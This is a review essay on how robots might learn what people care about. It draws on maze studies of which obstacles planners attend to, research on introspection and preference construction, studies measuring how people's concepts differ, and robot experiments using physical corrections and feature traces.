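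Their revised theory averages each obstacle's probability with the mean probability of its neighbours within three squares. If a wall with probability 0 has a single neighbour, a relevant wall with probability 1, its probability rises to 0.5. The relevant wall's probability falls to 0.5 if it has no other neighbours. This fitted the awareness ratings better in all three data sets, but in the new experiment the improvement came only from mazes whose relevant obstacles were spread over both the left and right halves. When the relevant obstacles were mostly in one half, people came closer to the ideal without any adjustment.

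A person would probably notice an apple on the coffee table if it were beside the laptop, but not if it were at the far end. In the first case, a robot that asks people what they noticed and treats the answer as a list of what they care about would learn a spurious apple feature.

The size of the spillover varied widely between people. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues measured it for each person as the slope of the coefficients from the nearest obstacle to the farthest, with stronger spillover giving a more negative slope. The average slope was −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and some people's slopes were almost flat. People with steeper slopes also had sparser representations, meaning they reported being very aware of some obstacles and unaware of others. The correlations between slope and sparsity were −0.35, −0.49 and −0.51 in the three data sets.

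These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both quantities come from the same ratings. Someone who rates every obstacle near the middle of the scale will have a flat slope and a low variance, however they represented the maze. Spillover in one kind of maze predicted sparsity in another kind (−0.48 and −0.42), which makes a fluke of particular trials less likely, but a person's habits in using the rating scale would also carry over between mazes. The awareness ratings also agree well with the memory and mouse measures, but those correlations (0.65 to 0.86) compare obstacles across separate groups of people, so they cannot establish that one person's representation is sparser than another's.

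With the same reservation, people seem to have lasting habits of attention. Some concentrated on one half of the maze even when the relevant obstacles were in both, and this tendency correlated at 0.88 between mazes that suited it and mazes that did not. When da Silva Castanheira and colleagues fitted the width of the attentional "spotlight" to each person on one set of mazes, it predicted that person's ratings on the other set much better than a single width for everyone did. They advise caution because each person completed few trials, and seven of the 35 people had no usable width. If the finding holds up, a robot could learn something lasting about how a person attends, even though what the person attends to changes with every layout.

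A robot would have trouble learning how a person simplifies a task from movement alone, because participants with quite different things in mind moved the dot in much the same way. They solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds and within nine moves of the best route. Surprisingly, they were a little faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the ideal.

Circumstances and practice also change how people simplify. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (2026) reports that people adopted simpler policies as their surroundings became less predictable, presumably because careful comparison was less likely to help. In *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, He and Lieder (2025) gave participants a series of planning puzzles whose best strategy was unfamiliar. Fewer than 1% of participants used that strategy on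 the first trial, and 29% did after 120 trials. A person who teaches a robot on its first day in the house may likewise think about the task differently a month later.

### Thinking of a wall only when it gets in the way

Value-guided construal does not explain how people work out what to ignore. To establish that wall B is safe to ignore, a planner has to work out what happens with and without it, which takes more effort than keeping it in mind. Ho and colleagues had a computer plan with every possible subset of obstacles, or 128 subsets for a maze with seven, but they said clearly that they were not proposing that people do this.

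Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a procedure that requires less computation. The planner starts with almost nothing in mind and imagines following a route. Before each imagined step, they check whether an obstacle is in the way. If one is, they add it to their representation, replan and continue. Obstacles that have not come up for a while may fade from memory.

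In the small maze above, the just-in-time account gives the same answer as value-guided construal. The player imagines the upper route because it is shorter, runs into A, adds it and switches to the lower route. The two accounts differ if the routes are equally long. Value-guided construal still includes A, because a plan that ignores it may fail. Under the just-in-time account, a player who happens to imagine the lower route first never thinks of A. The same person could therefore have A in mind on one attempt and not on the next, even though the maze and the goal haven't changed.

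Chen and colleagues reanalysed all nine of Ho and colleagues' sets of measurements. On the memory test, their just-in-time account correlated with people's recall at 0.95 and value-guided construal at 0.93. This difference is too small to favour either account clearly, especially as their predictions correlated with each other at 0.95. The gap was much larger in the versions with hidden obstacles, where the correlations with what people uncovered were 0.88 against 0.65 on one set of mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 on the other. However, those versions made people discover obstacles one at a time, which is close to what the just-in-time account describes. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues did not reanalyse the hidden-obstacle versions.

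A new experiment tested the two accounts more cleanly. Participants predicted which of five bins a ball would land in after falling through an array of bumpers, then answered questions about where the bumpers had been. Some bumpers were reliably hit but did not affect which bin the ball landed in, while others had a large effect but were hit only about half the time. Value-guided construal implies better memory for the bumpers that affect the result, while the just-in-time account implies better memory for those the ball reliably hits. Participants remembered the reliably hit bumpers better, and their recall correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time predictions and at −0.65 with those of value-guided construal.

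Predicting where a ball goes is a different task from choosing a route, so this result does not establish how people plan. Chen and colleagues also note that their displays were static and contained at most a few relevant objects. They expect people in familiar places to combine the step-by-step procedure with what they already know.

The dispute affects how a robot should ask people what matters in a task. If value-guided construal is right, what a person has in mind is a fair guide to what would change the outcome. If the just-in-time account is closer to the truth, it is more like a record of one imagined run. Someone might remember the apple because they pictured the mug passing it, and forget the laptop because it was on the side of the table they didn't picture. In that case, a robot would do better to have the person imagine several routes before asking what matters.

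### Inferring what someone overlooked

So far the experimenters knew the goal and studied what people left out. A robot has to work in the other direction, from behaviour to the goal. The joint program that Rane and colleagues tested on their grid game does this by treating the reward R and the player's picture of the world W as two unknowns:

P(R, W | moves) ∝ P(moves | R, W) · P(R, W)

The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with that reward and that belief about the world would make those moves. The second is how plausible that combination of reward and belief was before the moves were observed.

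This can reverse a conclusion. In the hard case, the player went to pink on one grid and to yellow on the two grids where pink was behind notches. Suppose players go to their preferred goal 90% of the time when they think both goals are open, and always go to the open goal when they think only one is open.

| Player | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, understands notches | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
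| Prefers yellow, understands notches | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Prefers pink, overlooks notches | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow, overlooks notches | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who considers only the top two rows concludes with 90% confidence that the player prefers yellow. More trips in the same pattern would make this observer more certain of the wrong answer. An observer who gives all four rows equal prior weight concludes with 83% confidence that the player prefers pink.

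The conclusion depends on the observer's prior. If the observer believes that only one player in twenty overlooks notches, the same three trips favour yellow again, at about 60%. Joint inference therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how often people overlook such features.

The instructions warned Rane and colleagues' participants that notches can be hard to see and that players might not be paying attention to them. After watching the replays, participants answered two true-or-false questions, one about whether the player realised that notches were passable and one about the player's preference. In the hard case, 70% got the preference right, which shows that people can allow for someone else's construal after a hint, but not whether they would think to do so unprompted. A robot in a kitchen gets no hint about which fact its owner has missed. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that their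 hand-written set of construals would be "clearly insufficient" in real settings, which have countless more features.

Banerjee and colleagues use value-guided construal to measure such blind spots, an approach they call attention-aware inverse planning. They add a personal bias to the value of each construal:

P(construal) ∝ exp(VOR + Σ λᵢ · number of objects of type i in the construal)

A negative λ for ice makes a driver likely to leave ice out of the plan, and a positive λ for traffic cones makes the driver likely to think about cones even when they are irrelevant. The bias competes with the value of noticing the object. In one simulated scene, a driver with a λ of −10 for ice drives over the first of two ice patches but avoids the second. At −100, the driver drives over both and risks sliding into parked cars.

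A single choice between two paths can't show whether a person overlooked the laptop or didn't mind it. Longer behaviour can help distinguish the two. Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 drives by a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice, and fitted a standard reward learner to them. The learner assumed that the driver paid full attention. It could explain the driving by a liking for ice between cones, random errors or a different discount rate, but it still could not reproduce the driver's behaviour. The original driver used two icy gaps about equally often, while the fitted version mainly used the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This was a single scene chosen to make the point, and a learner with a richer set of possible rewards might have come closer.

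They then tested the method in a realistic driving simulator, using ten scenes from recorded traffic. From 80 drives per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, they recovered three biases in how 215 simulated drivers attended to other cars. A car that records every journey could easily collect that much data, but few people would repeat a task like carrying a mug across a table 80 times to teach a robot. As in their grid-world test, the researchers supplied the true reward and simulated the drivers, so we don't yet know how well the method works on people.

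### Asking people what mattered to them

The classic case against the simpler method of asking people directly is Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer raised the possibility. People also made the opposite mistake. When some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, the noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one.

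Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to how they make judgements, and instead explain them with general theories about what usually influences such judgements. In one study, some students read an extract from a novel and said how certain passages had affected them. Others read the extract without those passages and said how the passages would have affected them. The two groups gave almost the same answers, and both were wrong. If this also applies to judgements about mugs, asking Ana what she cares about yields roughly what anyone would guess about a typical person, which a language model can already supply.

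They admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but said that this attempt largely failed because they predicted the effects no better than the participants reported them. Under their theory, people can also report a cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible. A laptop beneath a full mug is both, so even on their view people should report such obvious concerns correctly.

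The strongest modern evidence is more favourable to self-report. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices. The average correlation within a person was 0.80 and 0.86 in two housing studies, and 0.57 in a third study about films. About half of the participants in the housing studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44.

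Morris and colleagues also tested whether people were just applying general theories. They showed each chooser's decisions to an observer, who was paid for accurately reporting the chooser's weights. The choosers weren't paid for accuracy, but their reports were still more accurate, with an average correlation 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. So people apparently know something about their own choices that an outsider can't easily infer, and a robot should learn more by asking Ana than by guessing.

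The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues gave people nine labelled attributes and told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, whereas nobody had listed position as an attribute for the people choosing stockings. The Morris result therefore supports asking people for weights once the robot has the right features, but it is little evidence of whether people can supply those features. Fitted weights also reflect both how much a person cares about an attribute and whether they notice it, so someone who hated traffic but overlooked it in every choice would count as accurate for reporting that they gave it no weight.

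Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the measures that Morris and colleagues collected reliably predicted it, including questionnaires about how well people thought they understood themselves. A robot therefore has no obvious way to tell whose answers to trust, except by comparing them with what each person does.

### When the question shapes the answer

Even an accurate report of past choices may not describe a preference that existed before the choice. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result, using real money and controlling for several economic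 explanations, but they replicated it. Slovic and others later argued that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the form of the question affects what they construct. For example, choosing between gambles draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing them draws attention to the size of the prize.

A robot might run into the same problem. It could show a person two paths and ask which is better, or ask how many seconds of delay each path would be worth. If the first question makes people think about spills and the second makes them think about time, the same person could rank the paths in opposite orders.

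Schilbach's (2020) MIT economics lecture, *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, covers Nisbett and Wilson together with a related idea, coherent arbitrariness, which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec introduced in 2003. They asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, although their prices for different products were still in a sensible order. Later experiments have found weaker effects of this kind, so the size of the effect is in doubt. If the pattern carries over to robot tasks, people might consistently want the mug farther from the laptop than from the fork, while the number of centimetres they ask for depends on the first figure the robot suggests. The robot should then rely more on the ordering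 than on the distances.

### From a maze to a kitchen

In the maze experiments, the researchers set the player's objective, which is to reach the goal while losing a point for each step, so they can calculate which walls are relevant and compare that with what people noticed. With the mug, nobody can do this calculation until they know the person's weights. The maze experiments are good evidence that people leave out facts that don't serve a known goal, but they give no direct evidence about how people's goals differ, because everyone had the same one.

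The stakes were also small. A player who forgot a wall lost a few seconds or a ten-cent bonus, whereas someone who forgets a laptop may ruin it. People probably overlook fewer things when mistakes are more serious. But they may overlook more in familiar places, because they plan a route through a new maze with some care and often carry coffee through their own kitchen while thinking about something else. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues say it remains to be shown whether their effects extend beyond navigation to other kinds of planning.

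Another difference is who does the task. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, seeing the maze or following a trail could not fully explain which obstacles planners remembered. A person watching a robot carry a mug is more like the people who followed a trail, because the robot has done the planning. What they notice may differ from what they would consider if they carried the mug themselves, so a representation elicited in one role may not apply to the other.

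Some of the laboratory methods could work for the kitchen task with little change. A researcher could hide the objects in a picture of the table and let a person uncover them while planning the mug's path, or test afterwards which ones the person remembers. This would show whether the person had considered the laptop, without the robot having to mention it. But these methods work only for things that have a location in the picture. They would miss the mug's tilt and the speed at which it approaches somebody's face, which a person can care about without ever looking for them.

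## Measurements of how far people's concepts differ

Some psychological studies, unlike the maze experiments, measure differences between people directly by asking them what they mean by ordinary words. These studies did not involve robots, but a robot told "don't get too close" must interpret "close" as the speaker does. A designer who asks a few people and then builds a robot for everyone also assumes that the rest would have answered similarly.

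### Counting the concepts behind one word

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people online. Half answered questions about ten animals and half about ten American politicians. Each person got one target, such as the finch, and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", one for each pair of the other nine items. Each question came up twice, and participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

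When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer in 88% of cases. Between people, the average reliability was 50%, with a range of 33% to 62%. Marti and colleagues take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree, but the 88% and the 50% are probably not comparable. If a share p of people choose one of the two answers to a question, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is always at least 50%. Plain agreement could not fall to 33%, and it could average 50% only if people split evenly on every question, including whether a finch is more like a robin or a whale. The reported 50% must come from some other calculation.

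The main analysis is more informative because it uses each person's whole set of answers. About 90 people judged each target, and a statistical model finds the best way to divide them into groups by scoring each division on simplicity and fit. Each group represents one concept of the target, such as a finch.

The simplicity score comes from a rule called the Chinese restaurant process. Diners arrive one at a time, and each joins a table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or occasionally starts a new one. The tenth diner starts a new table one time in ten. With 90 diners, we expect about five tables before seeing any answers, so the rule favours a small number of groups, but not necessarily just one.

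The fit score is higher when people in the same group answer alike, but it allows for some noise. Marti and colleagues set the noise so that two members of a group would agree on a question 88% of the time, which is how often one person gave the same answer when asked a question twice.

Putting two people in one group rather than in separate groups makes each matching answer 1.76 times as likely and each mismatch 0.24 times as likely. Multiplied over 36 questions, these ratios favour a single group if the two disagree on ten questions or fewer, and separate groups if they disagree on more. For the full sample, a computer starts with everyone in one group and repeatedly reassigns people one at a time, usually to where they fit better. After hundreds of rounds, this gives a range of plausible divisions, and the researchers count the groups in each.

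A sample of 90 will miss rare concepts, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. If a survey finds many species only once, it has probably missed many others. The basic formula adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of groups found, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If the model finds nine groups, including four with one member and two with two, the estimate is 9 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 13. The version in the paper adds a correction based on the numbers of groups with three and four members.

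In a second experiment, 16 people listed adjectives for the same animals and politicians, and 1,000 others answered yes-or-no questions about whether 105 of these adjectives applied to each of two targets ("Is a finch smart?"). People gave the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, and the model found a similar number of groups to the first experiment.

| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
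| Groups in the sample, similarity questions | 5–13 | 9–19 |
| Groups in the sample, adjective questions | 6–11 | 6–16 |
| Chance that two people share a group, similarity questions | 14–70% | 13–33% |

With the species formula, the estimated number of concepts per word in the population ranged from about 5 to 50 in the first experiment and from 6 to 66 in the second. Marti and colleagues summarise this as at least ten to thirty variants, even for common nouns.

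For a robot, the chance that two people share a concept (the last row of the table) matters more than the number of groups. If 100 people form ten groups of ten, two people chosen at random have a 9% chance of sharing a concept. If one group has 82 members and the other nine have two each, the chance is 67%. Marti and colleagues conclude that most people you meet will have a measurably different concept from yours. This holds for every politician they tested but not for every animal, since the chance of sharing a concept is as high as 70% for animals.

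### How far to trust the counts

The number of groups depends on how much noise is assumed. If Marti and colleagues had assumed 95% agreement within a group, two people would count as different after eight disagreements out of 36. At 75%, they would count as different after fourteen. The true figure may well be below 88%, because participants answered the repeated questions in the same session and could have remembered their answers. Repeating the questions a month later would be a stricter test.

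The model also uses the same noise level for everyone. Someone who clicked at random would disagree with any other participant on about 18 questions, and would look like the only holder of an unusual concept. Marti and colleagues excluded nobody, and the species formula magnifies the effect of random clickers. In the example above, two of them would raise the estimate from 13 to about 20.

Marti and colleagues instead expect their estimates to be too low, because a longer list of questions would reveal differences that 36 questions missed. They also got similar ranges when they removed the preference for fewer groups. Their second experiment gives some further reassurance, but less than the reported cosine similarity of 0.92 between the two experiments' counts for each word suggests. Any two lists of positive numbers of similar size have a high cosine similarity, and unrelated lists with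 a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.5 would score about 0.89. It seems safe to say that people have more than one concept of a finch, but I would not rely on there being ten rather than five.

The adjectives show more clearly what people disagree about. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Most also agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but disagreed about whether he is interesting. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about the word "graceful" rather than about seals. Either kind of disagreement would be a problem for a robot that has to follow instructions.

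People were mostly unaware of these differences. On most questions they expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, whether the real figure was near zero or near 80%. Their guesses rose only when actual agreement was higher still. Some of the largest overestimates are probably slips, since a person who clicks the wrong animal thinks they gave the common answer when almost no one else chose it. But slips do not explain well why the guesses were so flat across the middle of the range. If the same is true of household tasks, a person teaching a robot will often not realize that their idea of "close" is unusual, and so will see no reason to explain it.

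### Why an average can describe nobody

Tucker and Messick (1963), in *An Individual Differences Model for Multidimensional Scaling*, objected to the usual practice of averaging everyone's similarity ratings and drawing a map in which similar things lie close together. The map described an "average person", and researchers treated departures from it as random error.

Their example used students' ratings of how similar 20 political leaders were in their thinking. An earlier analysis had averaged Democratic and Republican students separately and produced two nearly identical maps, each with seven dimensions. Tucker and Messick found that a single viewpoint could not account for the ratings of 39 students with contrasting politics, so they constructed three. The first had a single strong dimension, apparently approval, with Hitler and Stalin at the far end, so a seven-dimensional map would misrepresent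 a student who held it. The second had two main dimensions, party and approval, and the third had five or six that were hard to interpret. Tucker and Messick had picked the students for their differences and placed the three viewpoints on a plot by eye, so the example shows that an average can hide such differences, but not how often it does.

In 1970, J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published a method that keeps what people have in common. Willem Heiser explains it in a 2016 commentary for the Psychometric Society. Carroll and Chang complained that Tucker and Messick's approach was little better than drawing a separate map for each person. In their own model, INDSCAL, everyone shares one set of dimensions but gives each dimension a personal weight. With two dimensions, the distance between two things for a given person is:

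distance² = w₁ · (difference on dimension 1)² + w₂ · (difference on dimension 2)²

Suppose Ana and Ben, from the earlier example, compare three mug paths. Path 1 passes 10 centimetres from both the laptop and a person. Path 2 passes 10 centimetres from the laptop and 40 from the person, and path 3 passes 50 from the laptop and 10 from the person. Ana attends only to the laptop, so her weights for the laptop and the person are 1 and 0, while Ben attends only to the person, so his are 0 and 1.

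| Paths compared | Ana's distance | Ben's distance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| 1 and 3 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 and 3 | 40 | 30 | 35 |

Since 15 + 20 = 35, a map of the averages puts the paths on one line, with path 1 between the other two. The map shows three different paths that vary in a single respect, but Ana and Ben each see two identical paths and a different third, and they disagree about which path is different. INDSCAL describes both people's views exactly, using two shared dimensions and separate weights for each person.

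Differences between people also help INDSCAL identify the right dimensions. On an ordinary map, rotating the axes leaves all distances unchanged, so the data do not determine which direction corresponds to "laptop". When people weight the axes differently, rotated axes no longer fit the data. These weights measure how much a dimension affects a person's similarity judgments, not how much the person cares about it.

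Similar averaging is still common, partly for practical reasons. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a project that collected 1.46 million answers to questions about which of three objects is the odd one out. The answers came from many people, but the formal description attributes them to "a representative human participant". Researchers used the answers to derive 49 interpretable dimensions for 1,854 kinds of object, and these dimensions predicted individual choices well. The objects form about a billion possible sets of three, so one person could answer only a tiny fraction of the questions.

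But pooling people's answers makes disagreement look like indecision. When asked which of the three paths is the odd one out, Ana always picks path 3 and Ben always picks path 2. The representative participant picks each of these half the time, as an undecided person might. More answers from the same two people would not correct this unless the researcher recorded who gave which answer.

In *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects*, Colón and Rogers asked people to compare computer-generated pictures three at a time. They found that people fell into a limited number of groups, each with its own way of organising the pictures. Using one representation per group may therefore be a workable middle ground between a single average and a separate representation for each person.

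### Comparing definitions in people's own words

Yes-or-no questions can detect only the differences that researchers ask about. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) instead had 125 people write definitions of nine words: plant, flower, rose, clothing, jacket, blazer, game, board game and chess. People completed sentences such as "A plant is..." in 100 to 150 characters. The researchers converted each definition into a list of 768 numbers using a sentence encoder, a neural network that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They then compared every pair of definitions of the same word.

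The first measure, sharedness, is the average similarity between two people's definitions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket", and in all three domains the broadest word was the least shared. Even unrelated definitions score well above zero, so these scores indicate less agreement than they seem to. Converted to the same scale, definitions of "rose" and "jacket" have an average similarity of 0.665, and definitions of "rose" and "flower" have an average of 0.798. Two people's definitions of "plant" were therefore slightly less alike, on average, than a definition of "rose" and one of "flower". Such comparisons are rough, because an encoder may draw finer distinctions in some domains than in others.

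The second measure, idiosyncrasy, splits the distance between two definitions into an average, an amount for each of the two people, and a remainder. The personal amounts accounted for 64.6% (for "game") to 72.5% (for "jacket") of the variation. A high value means that some people's definitions are far from nearly everyone else's. That could happen because they wrote clumsily, so the percentage is not the share of a word's meaning that is private. If half the sample defined a game in one way and half in another, everyone would be about equally far from the rest on average, and idiosyncrasy would be close to zero despite the disagreement. Each person also defined each word only once, so the differences could reflect that day's choice of words rather than lasting personal meanings.

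A further test measured how well a person's definition of a word predicted their other judgements. Participants chose which of two descriptions better matched their idea of a word, for example a tall oak in a wild forest or a small orchid in a pot for "plant". The researchers predicted that each person would choose the description closer to their own definition. This was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.3% for how often people repeated their own choices. When the researchers used another participant's definition instead, the prediction was still right 60.6% of the time. Most of what the definitions could predict was therefore shared between participants, and using the person's own definition added only 2.4 percentage points. However, a definition of at most 150 characters may leave out most of what makes a person's concept unusual.

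A follow-up, *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026), applied the approach to 721,353 sets of word associations for 7,619 concepts. People agreed somewhat more about concrete words than abstract ones, but the correlation between concreteness and agreement was only 0.17. Differences in age or latitude predicted differences in meaning for some words, with correlations of about 0.2 at most. If this carries over to robots, a designer could not learn much about a user's concepts from their age and latitude.

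Durstewitz also gave the association task to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20 times for each of 25 sensitive concepts. For 22 of them, the model's answers were closer to people's answers than people's were to one another's. Human answers varied about 3.4 times as much as the model's. Any answer near the centre of people's answers would be similarly close to them, just as the midpoint between two points is nearer to each than they are to each other. A language model's guess about what a typical person wants may therefore be a good first guess for nearly everyone and still miss the differences between groups. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) reports that alignment training further reduces the diversity of models' concepts.

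### Same concept, different comparison

Similarity always depends on the respect in which people compare things. A penguin is like a chicken because both are birds, and like a whale because both swim in the sea. Two people with the same knowledge of penguins could answer differently because one thought of ancestry and the other of habitat. If each person kept to one basis throughout, each would answer consistently, and the clustering model would report two concepts. Marti and colleagues accept this limitation but reply that different answers still indicate some underlying difference.

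That reply is stronger as a claim about what people attend to than as a claim about what words mean, and the robot mostly needs to know what people attend to. But the basis for comparison can change with the situation. Durstewitz cites experiments in which people classified the same object differently depending on the use they imagined for it. The linguist William Labov's work on cups and bowls is a well-known example. A grouping of users based on their answers to questions about animals, or even about mugs, may therefore not hold in other situations, such as when they are late for work.

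People with different concepts also manage to cooperate. A customer who orders chicken gets it even if the cook thinks differently about penguins. One reason may be that most conversation concerns clear cases. Labov found more disagreement about unusual cups than about typical ones, and other researchers have found the same pattern with other concepts. However, Muttenthaler and colleagues cite evidence that mismatched word meanings predict failures of communication. In the mug example, Ana and Ben would probably agree that a path directly over the laptop is too close, but they might disagree about one that passes 20 centimetres to the side, where the robot most needs guidance.

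### What finches can tell us about mugs

There is no reason to expect the same number of groups for mug-carrying, because nobody in these studies had a task to do or anything to lose, and the counts for animals came from only 36 questions about ten of them. People might differ less about mugs, because everyone has carried one and knows what happens when it spills, or more, because their homes, bodies and tolerance for risk differ. The studies found more groups for politicians than for animals, possibly because people's concepts vary more where they hold strong opinions, but people also differ in how much they know about politicians.

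The findings about method and self-knowledge should transfer better. Disagreement between users may reflect real differences rather than noise, which a researcher can check by asking the same person twice. People's confidence that others share their view is a poor guide to whether others do. To measure the differences that matter for the mug, a researcher could show people recorded paths, ask which are most alike, and repeat the questions on another day and in another room. This would show which features each person uses to tell the paths apart, but not which paths they want, because two people may both sort paths by speed while one prefers fast paths and the other slow ones.

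## Robot studies that elicit features through movement and comparison

Robotics researchers have tried to elicit features in several ways. They have had people judge which paths are alike, push a robot's arm mid-task, drag it away from objects, and rank its movements. Unlike the studies of finches and politicians, these studies give people a robot and a task, but in most of them the researchers told participants what to care about.

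### Noticing that a feature is missing

A robot carries a mug past someone who thinks it is too close, so she pushes the arm away. The robot represents only one feature of the task, height above the table. Her push also lowers the arm a little, and an ordinary learner takes this as a request to carry mugs lower. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a check for this mistake. The robot compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, she probably wanted something the robot has no feature for.

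The comparison yields an estimate of β, the number that expresses how closely behaviour follows the reward:

β = k / (2 · (‖push‖² − ‖gentlest push‖²))

The bars denote the size of the push, and k is the number of independent directions it can take. On the real arm, a push is a set of torques on seven joints, but this example uses two directions. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways has a squared size of 25. The smallest push that lowers the arm by the same amount is 3 units straight down, with a squared size of 9, so β is 2/(2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.06. If the sideways part is only half a unit, β is 4.

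The robot needs examples to interpret these values. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people push a robot arm to change a feature that the researchers named (the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from the person). They then calculated β with and without that feature in the robot's model, and it was significantly higher with the feature included. The robot uses the two sets of values to estimate the probability that a new push concerns a feature in its model, and it learns more from the push when that probability is higher.

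β still varied a lot among pushes that concerned known features, because some people pushed more skilfully than others. A clumsy person who only wants the mug lower could produce the same push, 3 down and 4 sideways, as the person who wants it farther away. β would then be the same for both, and no analysis of that one push could tell them apart. The calibration also relied on pushes whose purpose the researchers had assigned, whereas a robot in a home would not be told what each push was for.

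In the user study, another 12 people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, corrected a real robot arm in four tasks. The arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. Its model included the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Participants were assigned their goals by watching the faulty movement and then the one they were to teach. They tried both the new method and one that treated every push as reliable. When the feature was missing, the new method kept the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the target. When the feature was included, the two methods showed no detectable difference.

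Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids learning the wrong thing from it, but still carries the mug too close.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* extends the check to whole demonstrations, and two of its tests with 12 people show how it can fail. In one, participants kept a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that. From one starting position, β was low, as it should be. From another, some paths that avoided the body also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop.

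In the other test, participants had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot did have a feature for this. The feature added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the best path dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is more natural, and the robot treated a single demonstration of this kind as noisy. It identified the right feature with reasonable confidence only when it combined all 12 demonstrations. Low confidence can therefore also mean that the robot and the person measure the same concern differently.

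### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

Once a robot suspects that it is missing a feature, it can ask the person to teach it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the person teaches features with feature traces. For the laptop feature, she places the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

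Each trace tells the robot that the feature is stronger at every earlier position than at every later one. The robot trains a neural network φ to agree with these comparisons, allowing for some slips:

P(feature is stronger at s than at s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

In the expert experiments, a trace had 39 recorded positions on average, which make 741 pairs. Ten traces provide about 7,400 comparisons, although neighbouring positions carry much the same information. The robot also treats all the traces' starting points as equal to each other, and all their end points as equal to each other, which adds 90 pairs. Without these pairs, one trace might run from 1 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 0, and the network would have no common scale.

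Traces cover places that a good demonstration avoids. Someone who carries coffee carefully never holds it over the laptop, so her demonstrations contain little information about how the feature behaves there. When the network is ready, the robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the push it couldn't explain to adjust that weight. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* adds a version without the initial push, in which the person teaches each feature in turn and then the combined reward.

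In the first tests, an expert who knew how the algorithm worked moved a real arm to give 20 traces for each of four features and 40 for each of two harder ones. The robot learned most of them well. For the hardest feature, which penalised passing between two objects, it learned the general shape but not the detail. In three tasks with one missing feature each, traces led to more accurate rewards than demonstrations at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more recorded positions.

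The researchers also helped the network by choosing its inputs. It learned better from either the positions of the joints and objects or the orientation of the hand than from both together, because with both it picked up accidental correlations. A rule for choosing between the two automatically was right about 85% of the time. In a home, the robot would have to rely on that rule or ask its owner another question.

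The novices were 12 people from a university campus, all with technical backgrounds and 11 of them men. Because of the pandemic, they used a simulator and dragged the arm with a cursor. After practising on one feature, each gave ten traces for each of three others: distance from the table, distance from the laptop and personal space. Their features were far more accurate than an untrained network but less accurate than the expert's. The difference from the expert was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

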